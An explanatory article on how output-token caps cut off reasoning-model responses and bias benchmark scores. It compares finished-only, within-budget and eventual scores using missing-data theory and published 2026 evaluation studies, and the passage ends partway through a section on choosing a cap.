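# Output truncation as a hidden selection bias in evaluations of reasoning models

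## How a reasoning model's output gets cut off

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working helps on hard problems but can run to many thousands of words, so anyone testing the model has to limit the length of its output. Output truncation occurs when the model reaches that limit before it finishes. The tester then has a partial answer or none, and has to decide whether to count the response as a failure, drop it, or run it again with a higher limit. This decision can change the test result because truncated responses tend to differ from finished ones.

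### One cap for the working and the answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A reasoning model produces a reasoning trace (the working) and then a final answer, which is usually the only part a grader looks at. Providers commonly apply one token cap to the trace and answer combined. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a single setting limits the total of reasoning tokens, visible text and invisible formatting tokens, and the reasoning alone can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model ordinarily has no information about where the cap lies, so it does not shorten its reasoning as the limit approaches.

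*Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes one such failure. A developer asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to emphasise the importance of API compliance and set a cap of 100 tokens. The server stopped the model at the limit and returned an empty text field with the label `MAX_TOKENS`. The reply listed a total of 109 tokens, 10 of which were the prompt, so the model had produced 99 tokens that the developer could not read.

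The benchmark then scores the empty text automatically. The answer extractor, code that looks for a number or an option letter, finds nothing, and the scorer records a zero. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on training reasoning models, describes the same sequence and adds that the evaluator has often copied the low output cap from a set-up for models that do not reason, where it was sufficient.

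If the model is cut off partway through its answer, the reader sees a fragment. In *Incomplete text output*, another post on the same forum, a developer asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for one-line summaries of customer calls, with a limit of 200 tokens, and received "The root cause is inconsis". Two hundred tokens are more than enough for a sentence, but the reasoning had probably used most of them.

Fragments usually score zero too, though the score depends heavily on the grader. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology diagnosis, uses a parser that accepts only a committed conclusion from a long response, because a looser one would pick up any option letter the model had mentioned along the way. Language models can be inconsistent graders. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models graded the output of a dental-hygiene coach. All five gave the cut-off responses lower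 scores for instruction following, but one, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated them slightly more complete than the finished ones (0.807 against 0.781).

### The limits and the stop reason

A response can also end because it fills the context window, the most text, including the prompt, that a model can handle at once. When a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns, evaluators add limits on time, steps and money. *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes all of these limits and notes that an attempt that reaches one is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect".

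Providers attach a stop reason to each reply. The lists of possible reasons differ across OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason*.

| Limit | What stops the response | What the evaluator finds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | The provider's server | `max_tokens` from Anthropic; `MAX_TOKENS` from Google Cloud; status `incomplete` with reason `max_output_tokens` from OpenAI |
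| Context window | The provider's server | `model_context_window_exceeded` from Anthropic; the same label as for the token cap from OpenAI |
| Wall-clock time | The evaluation software | An entry in the evaluation log, if the software keeps one; no stop reason from the provider |
| Number of steps | The evaluation software, or the provider for tools that run on its own servers | A log entry; `pause_turn` from Anthropic, by default after ten rounds |
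| Spent credit | A cost limit in the evaluation software, or the provider's rejection of further requests | A log entry, or an error message in place of a reply |

The last row matters because a failed request has no stop reason. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, 17 responses used all 32,768 permitted tokens on reasoning and gave no final answer. The study classes these as exhausted budgets and separates them from a failed request to a Gemini model, which returned neither an answer nor a token count. The error record does not show whether the connection, the decoding or the model caused that failure.

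Even a reported status can be misleading. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reports a visibly unfinished response that arrived with the status "complete" and no reason given. An empty reply, however, has not necessarily been cut off. Anthropic warns that its models sometimes end their turn normally after two or three tokens with no content, typically after a tool has returned a result.

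Models can also leave a trace unfinished when no outside limit stops them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which studied how fine-tuning affects reasoning models, counts any trace that never closes as truncated and then checks how many of those reached the cap. In one configuration on a chemistry task, 41.8% of responses were truncated, and nearly all of those had reached the cap (39.8% of responses). On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, a fine-tuned model left 78.9% of its traces incomplete, but none had reached the cap, so raising it would not have helped. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator needs the stop reason, the token count and a check for a usable answer.

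### How far a cap can move a score

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, changing only the token cap between runs. At 256 tokens, the cap cut off 59.2% of the responses, and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512 tokens, it cut off 3.0%, and accuracy was 92.04%. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens added only 1.14 points of accuracy.

At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least one response in ten had already given the right answer when it hit the cap. A cut-off response is therefore often, but not always, missing its answer.

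That sweep appears to have run with the model's thinking mode off. In a separate run with thinking on, at the same cap of 256, every response hit the limit, the average answer was zero tokens long and accuracy was 8.4%. (The extractor presumably found the occasional correct number in an unfinished trace.)

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) compares Qwen3.8-27B's answers to 117 questions with and without a system that can add extracts from a reference database to the prompt. At a cap of 1,536 tokens, 42 of the 234 completions (17.9%) used every token on reasoning and returned no text. This left 28 pairs of answers with at least one blank, so O'Hare reran both halves of those pairs at 4,096 tokens. O'Hare then excluded three questions that still had one blank answer, one with the system and two without it. The final comparison therefore mixes 89 pairs at the lower cap with 25 at the higher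 one.

A side experiment in the same study suggests how heavier losses can affect results. It tested whether the extracts helped because they were relevant by substituting extracts meant for a different question. In the first attempt, with a limit of 1,536 tokens, each version of the prompt lost between 36% and 50% of its completions. Only 23 questions had answers for both kinds of extract, and the relevant extracts led by 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A second attempt allowed 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192. Losses fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%, and the lead shrank to 0.15. Neither lead is statistically significant after O'Hare's correction for multiple tests, and a change of that size can occur by chance with 23 questions, so the cut-offs may not be the cause. But the first attempt alone would have made the extracts look more helpful.

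### Which responses go missing

In practice, cut-offs are more common with particular models, questions and model behaviors. If they occurred at random, dropping the truncated outputs would shrink the sample but do no other harm.

Truncation rates differ widely between models. In *CaseScope*, which capped reasoning models at 4,096 tokens, 34.7% of responses from Qwen3.5-9B and 23.0% of those from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking ran out of tokens inside the reasoning trace. For each of the other six affected models, the figure was 5.7% or less. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of language and national identity in model answers, got complete answers from glm-5.1 in only about 23% of cases and from minimax-m2.7 in about 80%. The study then switched off reasoning for both models and raised the token limit for minimax-m2.7, which brought completion to about 95% and 99%, respectively. As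 a result, it measured both models in a mode that they do not use by default.

The reasoning effort setting also matters. In *Responses API* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer ran a small test that varied the reasoning effort while keeping the prompt and a 400-token cap fixed. Low effort produced no blank replies in five trials, medium produced two and high produced five.

*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found that reasoning models typically generate more tokens on the questions they get wrong, across model sizes and developers. In *TopoBench* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 made 900 attempts at spatial puzzles. The median length was 18,368 tokens for correct attempts, 42,326 for attempts in which the model gave up, and 34,924 for other failures. A cap of about 35,000 tokens would have removed most of the attempts in which the model gave up, about half of the other failures,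 and fewer than half of the correct attempts. The score among finished responses would then have been higher than the model's actual 34%. Part of the pattern comes from difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to both longer traces and more giving up, and *TopoBench* does not fully separate difficulty from failure.

Some outputs are cut off because the model gets stuck in a loop. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), 27 of 1,500 calls to MiniMax M2.5 returned nothing because the model repeated one paragraph until it reached the provider's limit of 32,768 or 65,536 tokens. The loops clustered on particular items, one of which failed under every experimental condition. Dropping all 27 affected pairs did not change the direction or significance of any comparison for that model, as might be expected with fewer than 2% of the responses missing.

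### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on, a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) gives concise definitions. For an evaluation, let $R$ be whether a response finished, let $Y$ be whether its answer is right, or would have been had the response finished, and let $X$ be everything the evaluator recorded for every attempt, such as the model and the question's difficulty tier.

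Data are *missing completely at random* if $P(R \mid X, Y) = P(R)$, meaning that whether a response is missing does not depend on the question, the model or the answer. A disk fault that destroys 3% of the saved responses, regardless of their content, would meet this condition. A flaky network connection probably would not, because longer responses keep the connection open longer, giving it more time to fail.

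Data are *missing at random* given what is recorded if $P(R \mid X, Y) = P(R \mid X)$. Despite the name, the gaps may follow a strong pattern, as long as the recorded facts account for it. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and the cap cuts off 10 easy responses and 50 hard ones. Of the responses that finish, 81 of the 90 easy ones (90%) and 20 of the 50 hard ones (40%) are right. Dropping the cut-off responses gives a score of 101 out of 140, or 72%. If the cut-off responses in each tier would have been right as often as the finished ones, the true score is 65%, which the evaluator can recover by averaging the two tiers' scores.

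Data are *missing not at random* if $R$ still depends on $Y$ after the evaluator has taken $X$ into account. Suppose that, in the same test, wrong attempts at hard questions run long, so that only 5 of the 50 cut-off hard responses would have ended in a right answer. The true score is now 57.5%, but weighting the tiers still gives 65%.

The evaluator's records are identical in the last two cases, so, as *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion* points out, no one can establish from the data alone that values are missing at random. The token lengths in *Medmarks* and *TopoBench* make the third case the safer assumption for reasoning models, unless the recorded difficulty is detailed enough to account for the link between length and error. Unlike medical researchers, who cannot recall a patient lost years ago, evaluators can often check by running the response again with a higher cap.

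"Missing at random" has more than one meaning in the statistical literature. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) found that several authors cite Rubin's definition, which concerns the data actually in hand, but state a stronger one that covers every dataset the process might have produced.

### Truncated or censored

Engineers and most papers on language models call a response that hits a limit truncated, while statisticians would say that its length is censored. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) defines $T$ as the number of tokens at which a response would have ended by itself and $C$ as the cap. When $T \le C$, the evaluator learns the length and can mark the answer right or wrong, but when $T > C$, the evaluator learns only that the length exceeds $C$. The second case is right-censoring, and it still provides some information, because a response cut off at 4,096 tokens would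 have been longer than that.

In statistics, truncation means that some cases never enter the data. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a review of methods for predicting equipment failure, gives the example of a fleet of power transformers observed since 1980. The records contain nothing about transformers that failed before then.

Cut-off responses that stay in the results file, with their token counts, are censored data. If someone deletes those rows and keeps no count of them, the file becomes truncated in the statistician's sense, and a later reader cannot work out the cut-off rate. Psychologists who study reaction times face the same choice when volunteers miss a response deadline. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* compares an analysis that uses the number of missed trials with one that ignores it. The two analyses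 agreed closely on simulated data, as expected, but differed substantially on real data, probably because the real responses did not quite follow the process both analyses assumed.

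## Choosing which score to report

An evaluator who keeps the cut-off responses in the results file can compute several scores from it, and those scores may rank the models differently. Three are in common use, and each is often published simply as "accuracy".

### Three scores from one run

For one response to one question, let $S$ be 1 if the response finishes within the limit and 0 if the limit cuts it off (the missing-data definitions above call this $R$). Let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is right, or would have been right without the limit, and 0 otherwise. A response that would never end, such as one stuck in a loop, has $Y = 0$.

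The *finished-only score*, $E[Y \mid S=1]$, is the share of finished responses that are correct. Someone who already has a complete answer can use it to estimate how likely that answer is to be correct.

The *within-budget score*, $E[YS]$, is the share of all attempts that finish within the limit and succeed. Anyone who plans to use the model under the same limit needs this score, because it counts unfinished attempts as failures.

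The *eventual score*, $E[Y]$, is the score the model would get if every response could run to its natural end, so it measures ability at the task without a length limit. The evaluator can't compute it from the results file alone because $Y$ is unknown for the cut-off responses. They have to rerun those responses or estimate what they would have scored.

The within-budget score is the finished-only score multiplied by the share of responses that finish:

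$$E[YS] = P(S=1)\,E[Y \mid S=1].$$

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model finishes separately from how often its finished answers are right, because similar overall scores can have different causes. In tests of 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles about people whose circumstances keep changing, many of the less efficient models finished their responses but got the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often ran out of tokens. A developer would fix the first problem by improving the model's reasoning and the second by raising the token cap or shortening the trace.

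*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* uses a form of survival analysis to predict the shares of right, wrong and unfinished attempts at any given output cap. Even without such a model, publishing the three counts takes no extra work and lets a reader calculate both the finished-only and the within-budget score.

### Failure or missing data?

The argument for scoring a cut-off response as a failure is that users face limits too. Tokens cost money, people stop waiting, and a product that calls a model usually caps its output. If the reply is empty, the product has failed, however good the unfinished reasoning was. Dropping cut-off responses also creates a bad incentive, because a model that runs out of tokens on the hardest questions scores higher than one that finishes them and makes mistakes.

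*Same Scores, Different Decisions* follows this reasoning and keeps every invalid response in the denominator. In a follow-up round, nine requests returned service errors. The study published scores both with these nine counted as wrong and with them retried, but it never retried a cut-off response. All nine succeeded on the first retry, and the scores barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had six of the errors, rose from 80.02% to 80.47%.

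*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing reasoning in different languages, borrows the intention-to-treat principle from clinical trials. Under this principle, researchers analyse all patients in the groups they were assigned to, whatever happens afterwards. The protocol therefore keeps timeouts, memory failures and cut-offs in the count. It allows one replacement run, and only for a fault shown to be unrelated to the language under test. It does not count a trace that uses up its token allowance as a failure if the model still gives a valid answer from a separate reserve of tokens.

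The argument for treating a cut-off as missing data is that the evaluator chose the limit. Kaiser and colleagues gave every model 32,768 tokens for input and output together, to fit the smallest context window among the models they tested. The cut-offs they recorded for the two Gemini models therefore depend partly on another model's context window. A customer who uses only Gemini has no reason to apply that limit.

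*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes the same argument for agents. It set step limits in advance, ranging from 7 on the question-answering set HotpotQA to 50 on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks. It treats an attempt that reaches the limit as having an unknown outcome, but counts malformed output as a failure because it suggests that the agent was struggling. The distinction is reasonable, but a limit fixed in advance can still cut off some kinds of attempts more than others. Agents that struggle also tend to take more steps, so the unknown outcomes are probably worse than the known ones. The argument therefore supports treating these attempts as missing, but not dropping them.

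Scoring every cut-off run as "no success" can also mislead when the evaluation counts bad behaviour. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested how often a model commits to a wrong answer, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash when the car needs to be there too. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the model's thinking mode appeared to make the error in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the condition. Of the 35 thinking runs with no commitment, 31 had hit the cap partway through the reasoning trace and so contained no answer to score. The study repeated all 210 thinking runs at 4,096 tokens. None hit the cap, the error rates rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared.

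Drug regulators have faced a similar question. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises rules for testing medicines, distinguishes two reasons why a patient's result may be unavailable. The patient may stop taking the drug because of side effects. This also happens in ordinary practice, so it is part of the drug's effect, and a trial can count it as a treatment failure. Or the trial may close before the patient reaches the outcome. This gives no information about the drug, so statisticians have to treat the result as missing data.

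The same test works for token caps. If the limit will apply when people use the model, a cut-off response is a failure and the within-budget score is the right one. If the limit exists only because the evaluator had to end the run, the eventual score is the target and the cut-off responses are missing data. ICH also asks researchers to define the quantity they want to estimate before they design the trial, so that they don't base the choice on whatever data they collect. An evaluator who chooses the score after seeing the results can choose the one that favors a particular model.

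The eventual score also has a weakness, because some responses may never end. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested one reasoning model on 50 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. At a cap of 600 tokens, 58% of the reasoning traces were incomplete, and at 4,096 tokens 22% still were. The lengths fell into two groups, with 22 traces ending in under 750 tokens and 11 running past 4,000. Many current evaluations allow far more than 4,096 tokens, and some of the 11 might have ended with more room. But an evaluator can never observe an unlimited run. The evaluator can instead report the score at the highest cap they could run, along with that cap and the share of responses that still hit it.

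### How the cap enters the score

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, give a formula that shows where a capped score comes from. In it, $L$ and $b$ are the natural length of a response and the cap, called $T$ and $C$ above. The share of responses that finish is $F(b) = P(L \le b)$. Let $a_c$ be the accuracy of the responses that finish and $a_t$ the accuracy that the grader records for those that do not. Every response falls into one of the two groups, so the law of total probability gives

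$$\mathrm{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,a_c + (1-F(b))\,a_t.$$

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on the full GSM8K test set, with a cap of 512 tokens. They counted 37.4% of the responses as finished, with an accuracy of 99.0%. The remaining 62.6% had an accuracy of 31.8%:

$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 56.9\%.$$

This matches the accuracy they measured because the formula is an identity and all three inputs come from the same run. The formula is useful because each of the three scores corresponds to a different value of $a_t$. Setting $a_t$ to zero gives the within-budget score. Setting it to $a_c$ gives the finished-only score, so anyone who drops the cut-off responses is in effect assuming that they would have been right as often as the finished ones. The eventual score uses the accuracy the cut-off responses would have reached if they had continued.

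The published 56.9% is none of these three scores. It includes credit for unfinished traces, because the answer extractor fell back on the last number in the text, which was right 31.8% of the time. Without this credit, the within-budget score is about 37%. It could be as high as 41%, since the main analysis counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap. With no fallback at all, accuracy would have been below 6%, because very few responses, even finished ones, had an explicit final-answer marker.

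A more careful way to assess an unfinished trace is to have a second run produce an answer from it. Nie and colleagues passed 64 traces that had reached 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 to a non-thinking run with its own allowance of 512 tokens for the answer. This produced the right answer 68.8% of the time, against 37.5% for searching the traces directly. The result belongs to a different system, with two calls and a larger total token budget, but it suggests that many cut-off responses already contained most of the reasoning needed.

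The formula can also predict the score at an untested cap if $a_c$ and $a_t$ stay roughly constant. On five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, values measured at 512 tokens predicted the accuracy at 2,048 tokens to within 0.8 points. On MATH-500, the prediction from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was off by about 12 points because $a_t$ rose from 17.8% to 36.5%. Longer unfinished traces are more likely to contain the answer somewhere.

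### Thinking against non-thinking

Nie and colleagues used the formula to explain why Qwen3-8B scored higher on GSM8K under tight token limits when it answered directly, without a reasoning trace. With a 512-token limit, this non-thinking mode scored 93.1%, compared with 56.9% for thinking mode. At 256 tokens, the scores were 87.5% and 18.0%. Thinking mode reached 93.1% only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, using an average of 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 for non-thinking mode.

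The token budget at which thinking mode overtook non-thinking mode changed on harder tasks. On MATH-500, non-thinking mode led 68.4% to 54.8% at 2,048 tokens, but thinking mode led 71.0% to 68.6% at 4,096. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, thinking mode was 33 points behind at 256 tokens and 11 points ahead at 2,048.

They also conclude that the penalty for thinking under a tight cap grows with model size, since larger models write longer traces. These are their GSM8K results at 512 tokens:

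| Model | Questions | Thinking | Non-thinking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,319 | 56.9% | 93.1% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,319 | 15.5% | 93.2% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,319 | 18.4% | 95.5% | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 120 | 60.0% | 98.3% | 38.3 |

The gap doubles between the 8B and 27B models, but the 27B model is from a newer generation, Qwen3.5. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's traces finished, and even at 4,096 tokens it scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without. The gap was the same for the 9B and 27B models within Qwen3.5, and about two points larger at 32B than at 8B in the older generation, though that sample was small. The evidence fits a change in how Qwen trained the newer models at least as well as it fits an effect of size.

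*Broken Chains* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemini, a larger commercial model. Gemini solved 67% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, without reasoning, and 17% when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Other models reacted differently. With a tenth of the optimal number of tokens for each setting, Grok still solved 83%, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none.

These results do not show that reasoning makes a model worse at mathematics. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) adopts the rule that a thinking and a non-thinking mode should be compared only when they produce usable answers at similar rates. The rule is a sensible safeguard for claims about ability, and the answer rates in the GSM8K comparison at 512 tokens are much too different to meet it. But the low answer rate is itself the relevant result for a company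 that has to serve answers within 512 tokens, and the 36-point gap is a good reason to switch thinking off.

### How wrong the finished-only score can be

An evaluator who wants the eventual score but drops the cut-off responses makes an error with a simple form. Because $YS$ equals $Y$ when a response finishes and 0 otherwise, $E[YS] = P(S=1)\,E[Y \mid S=1]$. By the definition of covariance,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S) = E[YS] - E[Y]\,P(S=1).$$

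Substituting the first expression into the second and dividing by $P(S=1)$ gives

$$E[Y \mid S=1] - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The error has the same sign as the covariance between finishing and success. If responses that finish are more likely to be right, the finished-only score is too high. This is usually the case for reasoning models, because their wrong attempts tend to run longer. The error would be negative for a model that guesses quickly when it is stuck and writes at length when it is making progress. If finishing and success are uncorrelated, the error is zero.

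For calculation, another version is handier. Let $a_e$ be the accuracy that the cut-off responses would eventually have reached. The error is then

$$(1 - P(S=1))\,(a_c - a_e),$$

which is the cut-off rate multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both have to be sizeable for the error to matter.

Qwen3-8B's finished-only score on GSM8K was 99.0% at 512 tokens. Its score at 2,048 tokens was 93.1%, with about 7% of responses still hitting the cap. If we use 93.1% as a rough estimate of the eventual score, the finished-only score was about six points too high. By the same estimate, roughly 90% of the responses cut off at 512 tokens would have been right with more tokens. Scoring them all as failures is fair to a user with a 512-token limit, but it would be a very poor estimate of what the model can do.

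A tighter cap can make the finished-only score absurd. On MATH-500 at 1,024 tokens, only one of Qwen3-8B's 500 thinking responses (0.2%) finished. It was correct, so the finished-only score was 100%. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% finished and the score fell to 78.7%, even though the model solved far more problems.

A low cut-off rate is no guarantee either, if the evaluation scores answers in groups. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous preferences, lost 185 of one model's 8,640 responses to a token limit. Accuracy was 83.46% over all tasks and 85.29% over the finished ones, and it would have been 85.60% if every cut-off response had been right. The study also counted how often the model got all six tasks in a related group right. Here the cut-offs affected 144 of the 1,440 groups, or 10%. The score was 34.86% over all groups and 38.73% over the complete ones. Most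 of the 144 incomplete groups already contained a wrong answer, however, and even if every missing response had been right, the score could have reached only 36.53%. The finished-only score was therefore higher than any value the true score could have taken. (That upper figure is half of a worst-case bound, a method for auditing finished runs.)

When two scores are compared, their truncation errors cancel only if they are the same size. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model solved problems with and without retrieved material in the prompt. The output cap cut off 50% to 53% of answers with the material and 38.6% without it. In one condition, accuracy was 82.9% among complete answers, against a reported 63.6%. The study discarded the whole pilot, which seems right because, with unequal truncation rates, neither the reported accuracy nor the accuracy among complete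 answers could show whether the material had helped.

### Two models, three rankings

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, models A and B each attempt the same 1,000 questions under the same cap. Model A finishes 950 and gets 760 of them right. Model B is wordier, finishes 700 and gets 630 right. Model A leads by 76% to 63% if unfinished answers count as wrong, but Model B leads by 90% to 80% if they are excluded.

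B has the higher finished-only score, at 90% (630 out of 700) against A's 80% (760 out of 950). A has the higher within-budget score, at 76% against 63%, because A is 1.36 times as likely as B to finish, while B's finished answers are only 1.125 times as likely as A's to be right.

The eventual score depends on answers the evaluator has not seen. Suppose 10 of A's 50 cut-off responses would have been right, for a total of 770. B would finish behind A with 750 if 120 of its 300 cut-off responses would have been right, but ahead with 840 if 210 would have been.

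| Score | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished-only | 80% | 90% | B |
| Within-budget | 76% | 63% | A |
| Eventual, if 120 of B's cut-off responses would have been right | 77% | 75% | A |
| Eventual, if 210 would have been | 77% | 84% | B |

The error formula accounts for the differences. For A it gives $0.05 \times (80\% - 20\%)$, or 3 points. For B it gives $0.30 \times (90\% - 40\%)$, or 15 points, in the first case and $0.30 \times (90\% - 70\%)$, or 6 points, in the second. B overtakes A if more than 140 of its 300 cut-off responses (47%) would have been right. An evaluator could often find out whether B passes that threshold by rerunning a random 50 of those responses with a much higher cap.

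### Rankings that change with the cap

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked for such reversals in real models. They tested LLaMA-3 8B, LLaMA-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each model attempted all 2,017 questions at seven caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. They excluded dedicated reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because, they reasoned, a cap might not restrict those models' internal working. However, Qwen-3 32B, which they included, also writes a reasoning trace.

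The runs were scored in three ways. The within-budget score counts all questions and treats a cut-off response as wrong. The finished-only score counts, for each model, only the questions that model finished. The third score counts only the questions that all four models finished, so every model is scored on the same set. Results based on fewer than 30 questions were marked as unreliable.

To compare the leader with the runner-up they used McNemar's test, which looks at the questions that exactly one of the two models got right and asks whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. On the within-budget score the results were:

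| Benchmark | Cap | Leader | Runner-up | χ² | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | 59.57 | p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | 2.78 | not significant |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | 86.12 | p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | 15.86 | p < 0.001 |
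| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | 16.41 | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | 70.51 | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | 43.81 | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | 2.54 | not significant |
| GPQA | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | 1.07 | not significant |
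| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | 4.56 | p < 0.05 |
| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | 9.47 | p < 0.01 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | 0.02 | not significant |

A ranking reversal is convincing only if different models have statistically significant leads at different token limits. GSM8K meets this standard, with LLaMA-3.3 70B ahead at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS 20B ahead from 1,024. On GPQA, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, has a significant lead at 512 tokens and LLaMA-3.3 70B has one at 1,024, but the first would not remain significant after correcting for twelve comparisons. On MATH-500, only LLaMA-3.3 70B has a significant lead, so the change in ranking at 4,096 tokens (p = 0.11) could be chance. These tests don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that rankings reverse on all three benchmarks with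 p < 0.01.

McNemar's test also does not account for variation between runs. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 MATH-500 questions, using decoding that always picks the most likely next token and so should produce identical text each time. The model answered 29 of the questions correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other, and the scores differed by almost ten points. They attribute this to rounding that varied between runs.

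The same kind of noise probably explains another result in Guedes de Souza and Panisson's paper. On 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, a model that had been right at a lower cap was wrong at a higher one, even when they counted only finished responses. They interpret this as overthinking. But a cap has no effect on a response until the response reaches it, so if decoding were repeatable, a response that finished under a 512-token cap would be identical under a 4,096-token cap. Of the 1,193 cases they list in which both responses finished, 712 come from LLaMA-3 8B, the only model they ran through three different hosting companies.

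### The questions that every model finished

Cut-off rates differed widely between the four models. On GPQA at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B hit the cap on 59.7% of questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore checked whether the rankings stayed the same on the questions all four models finished.

On GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B still led Qwen-3 32B by 95.9% to 93.2% on 1,264 common questions (p < 0.001). That count seems inconsistent with the 15% cut-off rate reported for Qwen on the same benchmark, which would leave at most 1,121 questions. On GPQA, GPT-OSS led Qwen by 85.9% to 64.8% on 71 questions (p < 0.01).

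On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B led at 4,096 tokens with about 71% when every question counted, but Qwen-3 32B led on the common questions with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS ranked first because it finished more often, and that both rankings are valid but measure different things. They give neither the number of common questions nor a significance test for this case, so the size and reliability of Qwen's lead are unknown.

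Scoring all the models on a common set of questions solves one problem with finished-only scores. Those scores are hard to compare because each model finishes a different set of questions. ICH warns against comparing patients who stopped taking a new drug with patients who stopped taking the old one for the same reason, since the two groups may consist of different kinds of people.

But the wordiest model mainly determines which questions are in the common set. Qwen finished only about 80 of the 198 GPQA questions, so the common set had at most that many. The questions in it were much easier than the rest. GPT-OSS scored 85.9% on them and 51.0% on the full benchmark. The set also depends on which models are in the study, so adding a fifth, even wordier one would shrink it and could change the order of the first four even if their outputs stayed the same.

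The common set probably also favours Qwen, the wordier model. It includes a question only if Qwen finished its attempt, and finished attempts tend to be the ones that went well. GPT-OSS finishes nearly everything, so finishing is much weaker evidence that its attempt went well. This bias makes GPT-OSS's lead on the 71 GPQA questions more impressive and Qwen's lead on MATH-500 less so. Someone limited to 4,096 tokens can ignore the common set and choose between GPT-OSS 20B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, between which the test found no clear difference. To find out whether Qwen is better at maths, an evaluator would have to raise the token cap and rerun the questions Qwen did not finish.

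## Setting the token cap

An evaluator can avoid most of these reruns by setting a high enough cap at the start. To find one, they run a small sample of questions with a generous cap, measure the response lengths, and choose a cap near the top of that range. They then check that the scores no longer depend on the cap.

### Running a pilot

The pilot sample should cover every combination of model and task, because response lengths differ much between them. For each combination, the evaluator plots the share of responses that finish within a given number of tokens and chooses a cap from the upper end of the curve. If 99% of the pilot responses finish within 20,000 tokens, a cap of 20,000 should cut off about 1% of responses in the full run.

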